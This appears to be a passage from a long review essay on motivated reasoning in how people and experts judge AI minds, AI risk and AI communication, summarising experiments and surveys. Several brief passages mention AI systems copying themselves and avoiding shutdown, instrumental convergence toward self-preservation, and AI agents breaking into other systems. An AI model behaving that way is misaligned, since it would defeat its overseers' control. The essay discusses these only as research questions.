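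De Freitas and colleagues tried to remove such practical differences by describing robots that could do everything a human employee could. In one experiment, participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy and rated her from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul. The average rating was 8.60 among those who believed she was human and 1.68 among those who believed she was an advanced robot. The second group was also much less comfortable about shopping at the pharmacy.

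De Freitas and colleagues call this "anti-robot speciesism" and regard it as a preference for one's own species. However, a robot that looks human and does a human's job might still feel nothing. Someone can believe, rightly or wrongly, that consciousness depends on biology without wanting to protect human status.

Another of their experiments fits a simple threat account less well. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and asked them to write down why the argument was probably true. Everyone then saw a picture of a humanlike robot and rated it from 0 to 10.

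| Average rating | Video arguing that robots cannot have minds | Video arguing that robots can have minds |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could eventually have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Comfort in a store with such robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |

People who saw more distinctiveness threat were more comfortable, and nearly twice as interested in the robot as a companion, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this threat were the main reason people reject robots. They also accepted the idea of robot minds more readily than we would expect from people with a strong need to deny it, although having to write in favor of the idea may have influenced their answers.

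Participants rated how much the robot seemed to blur the line between humans and machines, and the experiment used this rating as its measure of threat. But people who have just accepted that robots could be conscious should think that line is less clear, whether or not this bothers them. The experiment may therefore have changed what participants believed about robots without making them feel more threatened.

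People also differ in how much they favor their own species. De Freitas and colleagues measured this two days before another experiment, using statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans." The highest-scoring 65% or so of the 610 participants rated a store significantly worse when its humanlike employee was a robot. The rest rated the two stores about equally. But the ratings measured willingness to shop in the store, and it is not surprising that people who value robots less want less to do with them. The scale also did not predict the reactions of participants who first thought the employee was human and later learned it was a robot.

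### Autonomy is more threatening than feeling

An AI with a mind might be threatening because it acts on its own or because it feels. Pauketat and colleagues separated these possibilities in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about a fictional AI assistant named Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on and change its own goals, while the sentient version had moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room. One experiment varied only autonomy, another varied only sentience, and the two largest tested every combination of the two. Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

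| Outcome | Describing Corion as autonomous | Describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Mind people saw in Corion | Rose in all three experiments | Rose more, in all three |
| Moral consideration for AI | Generally rose | Generally rose |
| Belief that AI is harmful | Rose slightly in all three | Rose in one, no change in two |
| Support for banning advanced AI | No change | Rose in one, fell in one, no change in one |

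In experiments that varied only one trait, sentience raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points on a 100-point scale, and autonomy raised them by about 28. People mostly accepted the description of a feeling machine and gave AI somewhat more moral consideration, which is evidence against the idea that such machines generally make people defensive. Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the experiment that did not mention autonomy, perhaps because readers assumed that a feeling machine would also act on its own. The researchers suggest that news about AI after the release of ChatGPT may also explain why the results changed.

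These results are limited because participants read about Corion's feelings as established fact. Someone can accept that a character in a story feels pleasure and still dismiss the same claim about a product on her phone. A better test of motivated dismissal would give people ambiguous evidence, such as a transcript in which a chatbot complains of distress, and see who finds it convincing. Another limitation is that the questions about harm were about damage to people, so they would not have detected a purely symbolic threat to human uniqueness.

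*AI-induced dehumanization* (2025) reports that when AI agents seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people attributed more humanlike minds to them and then judged humans to be less human, which led to various forms of mistreatment. The effect was weaker when the agents had abilities that no human has. If people were defending human status, they should have rated other humans more highly. The finding also gives people a reason other than pride to resist talk of AI minds, since they may worry about how employers will treat human workers.

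### Loneliness, attachment and the wish to be understood

People can also be motivated to see a mind that is not there. Bastian and colleagues cite earlier research in which people attributed minds to animals when they needed companionship. A chatbot that is always available and remembers earlier conversations could meet the same need, and its users may feel better understood if they believe it really understands them.

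Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, warns against treating every statement that a chatbot is conscious as a belief. He distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind such a statement. Five of them are particularly useful for separating motives, because different things should change what the person says:

| Attitude behind "my chatbot is conscious" | Does the person believe it? | What should change the statement |
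|---|---|---|
| Showing loyalty to a group, such as a forum for users of AI companions | Not necessarily | Answering in private |
| Playing along, as with a cartoon character | No | A serious question outside the game |
| Treating the chatbot as conscious as a precaution | Not necessarily | Evidence that the precaution is too costly |
| Belief based on evidence | Yes | Better evidence |
| Belief shaped by a wish | Yes | Losing the wish, more than better evidence |

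The same attitudes could lead people to deny that chatbots are conscious. An engineer who tells colleagues that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may have weighed the evidence, or she may be showing that she belongs to the group. Peters considers only people who attribute consciousness to chatbots, and starts from the view that there is little evidence for it in current ones. Even if that view is correct, a person can still deny chatbot consciousness out of loyalty to a group.

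A new user may believe that a chatbot is conscious without having a motive to believe it. Until now, everything that talked to her in full sentences was conscious, so she has some reason to think the chatbot is too. Peters counts this belief as unbiased as long as she would revise it when she learned more. A user who explains away every objection because she depends on the chatbot's affection is reasoning differently, even if both users give the same answer in a survey.

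Peters cites several studies on what users gain from AI companions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported more benefits to their mood, self-esteem and relationships the more conscious and humanlike they thought the chatbots were. Other researchers found that companions helped some people cope with grief, but that some users became less interested in human company.

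These studies show that believing AI is conscious could be comforting, but not that people believe it for that reason. Kahan's warning about circular claims of motivated reasoning applies here too. People who already think a chatbot is conscious may enjoy its company more, which would produce the same correlation. Heavy users have also seen more of how a chatbot behaves, so they differ from other people in their evidence as well as their needs. Peters acknowledges that users may not always need to believe a chatbot is conscious to get these benefits.

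An experiment could separate the effect of need from the effect of evidence by recruiting lonely people who have never used a companion chatbot. Researchers would arrange regular human company for a random half of them, then show everyone the same conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. If loneliness leads people to see minds in AI, those given company should attribute less of a mind to the chatbot. No study that Peters describes did this, so there is less experimental evidence about motives for granting minds to AI than about motives for denying them. This difference reflects what researchers have tested and does not mean that wishful belief is rarer than wishful denial.

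Peters also asks whether people deserve blame for such beliefs. Following the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, he calls an irrational belief "epistemically innocent" if it helps a person gain or keep knowledge or understanding, and no more rational belief available to them could do the same. For example, a bereaved man who believes a chatbot understands him might keep telling it about his life, and so hold on to his memories and his sense of who he is. Giving up the belief might be more than he could bear. Peters does not extend this excuse to people who simply find a chatbot more convenient than friends, or to developers who know how the system works and profit from claims about its mind.

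The argument holds only if the belief itself produces the benefit. If the man would talk just as freely to a chatbot he considered a machine, a less irrational belief would serve him equally well, and the second condition would fail. The fact that a belief benefits someone also doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Human identity and political identity

Protecting human identity differs from protecting a place in a political or cultural group. In Kahan's theory, a person who accepts a belief her group rejects risks her relationships with the people around her. A person who decides that a chatbot has feelings would still belong to humanity but might lose the sense that being human is special. Almost everyone could feel that loss, so wanting to avoid it might make people in general reluctant to see minds in machines, but it would not by itself explain why one political group is more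 reluctant than another. The two motives could coincide in a church or other community where people must believe that humans are unique to belong.

The experiments provide some evidence that AI makes people think about what distinguishes humans, but little evidence that people deny AI minds to protect that distinctiveness. They provide no evidence yet for a political or cultural motive, because participants were not told what their own party or cultural group believed about AI minds. Surveys have also found that politics hardly predicts those beliefs. The wish to use something without guilt has the best experimental support as a motive for denying minds, though most of that support comes from research on how people judge the minds of cows and sheep.

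Research on animals also shows why a link between political attitudes and judgments about minds would not be enough to show defensive reasoning. In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) measured American meat eaters' support for inequality between groups and for tradition and authority. In their first study, people with high scores saw less mind in farm animals, but a reminder of slaughter did not lower their ratings significantly more than other people's. A few subscales did predict a different reaction, though the researchers made many comparisons and treated these results as preliminary.

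An experiment on AI could test the effects of human identity and political identity separately. Some participants would read that AI is matching abilities once thought uniquely human, and others would read about trees. Within each group, a random half would also learn that politicians in their own party take the idea of AI minds seriously, and the other half would learn that those politicians dismiss it. Everyone would then judge the same ambiguous evidence about a chatbot. If people protect human identity, the article about AI should make members of both parties more dismissive. If they protect political identity, their judgments should match the views of their own politicians, whichever article they read.

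## Professional identity and interest in expert judgments of AI

People who work on AI have more at stake in judgments about it than most people do, because their income, reputation and friendships may depend on what they conclude. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Seth Baum with the conjecture that AI developers come to believe AI is good for society because the belief suits their careers. The same suspicion applies to people who study AI's dangers for a living, since their careers depend on the dangers being real.

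### The case for each suspicion

An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it, and she works every day with people who believe in its products. If she decided the products were harmful, she would have to leave, try to change them, or live with the conflict. In the meat experiments described earlier, students about to taste beef or lamb eased a much smaller conflict by rating the animal's mind lower.

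Research on other technologies also gives some reason to suspect that experts' professions influence their judgments of risk. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite studies in which technical experts were especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own discipline. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes a study in which physicists and chemists thought the benefits of nanotechnology far outweighed its risks, while toxicologists and social scientists saw about as much risk as benefit.

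Toxicologists have a professional interest too, since their work matters more if new materials are harmful. An AI safety researcher is in a similar position, because her grants, her job and many of her friends may come from a community that formed around the fear of a catastrophe. If she concluded that the risk was negligible, she would have to justify the career she had chosen. She is also unlikely to be proved wrong soon if she forecasts a catastrophe by 2100. Evidence of rapid progress likewise threatens the reputations of well-known critics of AI hype.

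These arguments show that experts have motives, but not that the motives affect their judgment. People also choose careers that fit what they already believe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computing graduates think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If 20% of the worried graduates and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 40 worried people and 16 others. About 71% of the new safety researchers are worried, compared with 17% of the remaining graduates, even though nobody has changed their mind.

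Researchers could separate the two explanations by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs. If engineers became less worried after joining an AI company, and applicants the company narrowly rejected did not, the job would be the likely cause. Even then, the engineers might have become less worried because of something they learned at work.

### What computing students think of AI's benefits

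O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the conjecture about developers by comparing the American public with 425 master's students in computing and analytics who had just finished a graduate course on AI at Georgia Tech. The researchers treated these students as experts and asked them the same five-point questions that the public answered in the 2021 survey.

| Opinion | Students' average compared with the public's |
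|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.82 points higher |
| AI that automates labor benefits society | 0.76 points higher |
| Self-driving cars benefit society | 1.29 points higher |
| Recommendation systems benefit society | 0.16 points lower |
| AI needs careful management | 0.28 points higher |
| The government should regulate AI | No clear difference |

The large gaps for self-driving cars and automated labor fit the conjecture, because companies expect to make a lot of money from both. But recommendation systems, which choose the posts and products people see online, are also a large business, and the students viewed them slightly less favorably than the public did.

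The students differed from the public in more than their training. They were younger, richer, better educated and less skeptical of technology in general, and 81% of them were men, compared with 49% of the public sample. Among the public, each of these traits was associated with more favorable views of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore called their evidence for motivated reasoning mixed, and suggested that background and values might explain more of the gap than professional interest. The student sample was too small to fit their main statistical model, so they could not use that model to estimate how much of the gap would remain between people with similar backgrounds.

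The sample is a weak test of the conjecture. Only 11.8% of the students, about 50 people, worked directly in AI. Most of the others worked in computing but not on AI, so their income depended on it less. This also weakens the counterexample, because a student who writes banking software has little reason to defend recommendation systems, even if the industry profits from them. A better study would compare engineers by what they build. If interest matters, engineers who work on recommendation systems should think better of those systems than similar engineers who work on self-driving cars do, and the reverse should be true for self-driving cars.

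The answers about oversight are somewhat harder to explain as self-interest. People who wanted to protect their industry would have reason to oppose regulation, yet the students supported it about as much as the public did, and they were more supportive of regulating predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Their stronger support for "careful management" is weaker evidence against self-interest, since they may have imagined people like themselves doing the managing.

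### How AI researchers weigh risks and benefits

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

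| Average rating | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky for me personally | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

To find out how people weighed risks against benefits, Brauner and colleagues fitted this equation to each group:

overall rating = a + b × perceived risk + c × perceived benefit

Among the researchers, the coefficient for perceived risk (b) was −0.195 and the coefficient for perceived benefit (c) was 0.623, so benefits counted about 3.2 times as much as risks. Among the public, b was −0.361 and c was 0.703, so benefits counted about 1.9 times as much. A researcher who saw 50 points more risk than a colleague, but the same benefit, would typically rate AI about 10 points lower overall. Two members of the public who differed in the same way would typically be about 18 points apart.

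Researchers may give risks less weight because they want to think well of their work, or because they are more confident that engineers can deal with the problems. Their ratings of risk and benefit also count against the first explanation. People who like a technology often consider it both useful and safe, so those who rate its benefits higher tend to rate its risks lower. This correlation was strong among the public (−0.64) but weaker among the researchers (−0.30). If researchers were defending AI, those who saw the most benefit should also have been especially likely to deny the risk. Researchers were also more likely than the public to expect AI to favor certain groups of people, which is an unflattering prediction about their own field.

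The sample may not represent AI researchers well. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 people through their own networks and lists of authors, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Nearly four in five of the researchers who answered were men, and the typical one was about 15 years younger than the typical member of the public.

Bao's survey was much larger, with 2,199 scientists in the United States who had published work related to AI. They rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects. Bao sorted them with latent class analysis, the method that Borwein and colleagues used on beliefs about the economy, and compared the result with an earlier survey of the public:

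| Main groups | AI scientists, 2022 | Public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits and high risks | 41% | 29% |
| High benefits and low risks | 23% | No such group |
| Low benefits and high risks | 21% | 33% |

The group that expected high benefits and low risks existed only among scientists, as the conjecture predicts. But on average, scientists expected more good from AI than the public did, and about as much harm. On a seven-point scale, scientists rated AI's chance of improving people's health at 5.3, compared with 4.0 for the public. Both groups rated the chance that AI would threaten personal liberties at 4.6, and they almost agreed about lost jobs. Scientists protecting their field would have had reason to play down these dangers too.

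Bao also found that conservative scientists saw more benefits and fewer risks than liberal scientists, the reverse of the pattern in the 2021 survey of the public, in which conservatives were less supportive of AI. Scientists who agreed that "scientists know best what is good for the public" also saw more benefits and fewer risks. This could reflect professional identity, since people who think highly of scientists may also think highly of what scientists make.

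In Bao's analysis, political and scientific values explained an additional 8.6 percentage points of the variation in perceived benefits and 4.6 points of the variation in perceived risks. Research field and collaboration with other disciplines added only 0.2 and 0.7 points. Computer scientists, whose careers are probably the most closely tied to AI, saw slightly more benefit than life scientists but also slightly more risk. However, everyone in the survey had published on AI, so they may all have had some professional stake in it.

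In medicine, AI can threaten an expert's standing instead of raising it. Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues surveyed medical students and physicians about a hypothetical medical AI system in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). People who thought the system threatened doctors' status or abilities were more resistant to it, and students felt more threatened than experienced physicians did. The survey measured professional identity more directly than the surveys of AI researchers did. But a student who expects the system to make mistakes could reasonably both oppose it and resent it taking over decisions, so the link between feeling threatened and resisting the system does not show that the threat biased anyone's judgment.

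### Why specialists disagree about catastrophe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind specialists' disagreement about AI catastrophe, whose probability they often call "P(doom)". Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their agreement with several statements differed by profession, on a scale from 1 to 5:

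| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups fall in the order that professional interest would predict on the first and third statements, but not on the last, where people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Academics' answers were also much closer to those of industry than to those of safety researchers, although many academics had no product to sell. The figures for safety researchers are very uncertain because probably only seven of them answered these questions, judging by their averages, which are all multiples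 of one seventh. Most of them came from the fellowship program that supported Field's research.

Field found that answers clustered into two worldviews. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others expected future systems to be agents with their own drives. The first group knew less about the ideas behind safety research. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them.

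The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Familiarity can also reflect professional identity, because people learn the vocabulary of the community they join. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could attribute their worry to ignorance.

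Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. None clearly changed participants' views. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave specialists much more time to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with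 excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

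| Median answer | Worried group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

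The debate accounted for only part of the small fall in the worried group's estimate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring result, after which she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of no such result, after which she would raise it to 29.7%. Her current estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

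0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. Questioning the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face attack would show whether such evidence does change the skeptics' minds.

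Most of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

These could be honest differences in judgment, but they also match each group's professional work. Superforecasters earned their reputations partly by distrusting dramatic predictions, while people who work on AI risk often have to reason about events without precedent. Each group also considered it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds, which is the finding closest to identity protection. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning, so a change of mind would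 suggest important new evidence. They acknowledge that pressure to conform could also explain this, and their study could not distinguish the two.

They later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its result is not unusual for this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done research with their intellectual opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. People can be hard to persuade even when they have no financial stake in the answer.

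### Whose forecasts were more accurate

If experts' interests distort their beliefs, their forecasts should err in the direction that favors those interests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

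The company leaders' errors fit the theory that interest produces optimism, but they were also the smallest. Superforecasters had no obvious stake in slow progress, and they did much worse. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders may be biased and still be more accurate, because they see unreleased models and can direct money and staff toward making their predictions come true.

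Todd also has a stake in the question, as a founder of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk. But he says he was among those who underestimated AI. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

Forecasters are sometimes more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several tests with the actual results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, expecting 62% when it was 82%.

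Accuracy about the speed of progress is weaker evidence of who is right about danger or benefit. A developer who wants to sell AI and a safety researcher who wants people to fear it both have a motive to predict fast progress, so the same result supports both. That result does give some reason to discount the superforecasters' very low estimates of catastrophe, since they expected humans to remain in charge until about 2450. But they also gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all cognitive work by 2100. Much of their confidence came from doubts that such systems would want to kill everyone or be able to, and benchmark scores don't test those doubts.

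### When AI companies ask for limits

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that seems to go against their commercial interest. It asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all from companies building the most advanced models. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the count at more than 1,200 by the next day.

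The number of developers who signed the open letter suggests that they don't believe only what suits their employers. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were also self-selected, so the letter does not show what most of their colleagues think.

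A company can also gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone. The letter says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. If the comparison holds, each company will race unless someone can make them all slow down, and each has a selfish reason to want that. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown or pause in June, without proposing to stop alone.

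Actions against a company's own interests are better evidence of sincere concern. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training its models. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI lost time by pausing, but it also had other reasons to do so, since it had to secure its systems and repair its reputation.

Critics see the same calls for limits as self-serving. In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would let the government block dangerous training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself.

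Such rules can favor established companies. If testing costs $20 million, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% at a rival with $100 million. Amodei's plan applies to frontier companies, so most start-ups would avoid these costs, but a small company catching up with the leaders might not.

The accusation becomes impossible to test if critics treat every company statement as self-serving, whether it praises AI or warns about it. They could instead examine who would gain from each rule. Expensive testing would probably help the largest companies. The waiting period would instead delay whoever had the strongest model and give competitors up to three months to catch up.

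## Communication that reduces motivated dismissal without exaggeration

A message that overcomes motivated dismissal can still leave people badly informed if it makes them more willing to believe any claim about AI, whether accurate or inflated. A better standard for judging messages is discernment, which is how much more people believe accurate claims than inaccurate ones.

### How to tell informing from persuading

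Suppose researchers ask people how likely two claims are to be true. The accurate claim is that AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The inflated claim is that nobody can shut AI agents down any more. The researchers then show some people a vivid message about the break-in and others a careful one.

| | Before | After the vivid message | After the careful message |
|---|---|---|---|
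| Belief in the accurate claim | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Belief in the inflated claim | 40% | 48% | 36% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 22 points | 30 points |

The vivid message raises belief in the accurate claim by 10 points and in the inflated claim by 8, so discernment, the gap in belief between the two claims, rises by only 2. The careful message is less persuasive about the accurate claim but improves discernment by 10 points. A campaign that measured only belief in the accurate claim would wrongly choose the vivid message.

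*Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who rated true news as much more accurate than false news. They doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones, and teaching people to be suspicious can make that worse. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. In Hong Kong they had no clear effect. Both effects had disappeared in the United States a week later.

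Discernment, the difference between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, can rise while a person's beliefs become less accurate overall. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims a person meets are true, and a course in spotting falsehoods lowers her belief in false claims by 10 points and in true ones by 3. Her discernment rises by 7 points, but she is now 3 points further from the truth on 90 claims and 10 points closer on only 10. Researchers should therefore report belief in true claims and belief in false claims separately, as well as discernment.

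Many claims about AI are forecasts that nobody can yet call true or false, so researchers could evaluate messages by varying the quality of the evidence instead. For example, they could show some people a careful safety test and others an anecdote with the same conclusion. A good message would make people respond more to the safety test than to the anecdote.

### Making facts less threatening

People may dismiss a fact because of what it seems to imply about their group. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested a way to avoid this on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. They call it two-channel communication because people take both information and cultural meaning from a message. Evidence of global warming usually comes with calls to restrict industry, which people who value free enterprise dislike. Geoengineering, the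 use of technology to counteract warming, instead suggests a role for human ingenuity.

In one experiment, researchers kept the scientific information the same and varied its cultural meaning. When people learned that geoengineering could supplement limits on carbon dioxide, cultural groups disagreed less about whether the climate science was valid. Critics had feared that geoengineering would make people complacent, but those who learned about it were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

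A smaller gap does not prove that discernment improved, because skeptics could have become more accepting of sound evidence or the other side could have become more doubtful of it. The experiment would also need a weak study alongside the sound one, to check whether a pleasant cultural meaning also makes people accept bad evidence.

Nobody seems to have published a two-channel experiment on AI. One such experiment could give all participants the same evidence that a model is dangerous, then mention either a new government agency or a prize for companies that invent better safeguards. Predicting which framing would appeal to which group is harder than it was for climate change, because egalitarians were unexpectedly favorable to AI in the 2021 survey.

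Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI risk as they listened. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as an emergency "kill switch", than to "more regulation" in general. This hints at a way to reduce motivated dismissal, but the focus groups tested which policies conservatives would accept, not how they judged evidence.

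Self-affirmation is meant to make the listener feel more secure without changing the message. Before seeing unwelcome evidence, people write about a value that matters to them, such as family. In theory, feeling good about one part of their identity makes them less defensive about another. Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues reported in 2007 that the exercise made people more open to opposing political views and more willing to compromise over abortion.

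In later experiments by several separate research teams, which Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published in 2022, self-affirmation consistently had little effect on political attitudes, factual beliefs or hostility between parties. No one seems to have tried it on beliefs about AI. It may work better when the threat is personal, as when an engineer reads that her own product is unsafe, but that is a guess.

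### Messengers from the audience's own group

In Kahan's 2011 experiment, people were more likely to consider a scientist an expert when he agreed with their cultural group. Communicators often conclude that they should find a messenger the audience already trusts.

A warning from one's own side can also be better evidence than one from the other side. Suppose a Republican voter is 50% sure that an AI danger is real. She thinks a Republican senator would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. She thinks a Democratic senator, who likes regulation, would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The Republican's warning should raise her belief to 75%, and the Democrat's should raise it to only 57%. However, the voter will also believe an exaggeration more readily if it comes from the Republican senator.

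The largest test of whether the messenger changes people's views on AI found almost no effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave most of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's environmental benefits or costs, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

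| Text | Change when it came from a scientist | Change when it came from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI's costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect, while the choice of messenger had almost none. But neither messenger belonged to a particular party or culture, so the experiment did not test whether people trust messengers from their own group more.

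The texts also changed beliefs about topics they didn't cover. Reading about AI's energy use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Reading about energy-efficient buildings raised their willingness to pay for a chatbot by 8.0 points. People seem to have formed a general impression of AI as good or bad instead of judging each question separately.

The focus groups provide weaker evidence that messengers matter. In the first round, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may distrust these men, or may find it odd for anyone to warn about a product they sell. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people discounted a chatbot they thought favored the other party, so a messenger from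 the opposing side can make a message less persuasive. It is still unknown whether a messenger from the audience's own side helps with messages about AI.

### Statements of expert consensus

Telling people that experts agree should help if they underestimate the agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* measures the effects of telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The table shows each effect as the number of places a person in the middle of a ranking of 100 people would move up, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

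| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Places gained |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 18 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 4 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 2 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 1 |

People learned what scientists think but barely changed their own views. In 2017 Kahan similarly objected that the message in an influential American experiment had not significantly changed people's beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

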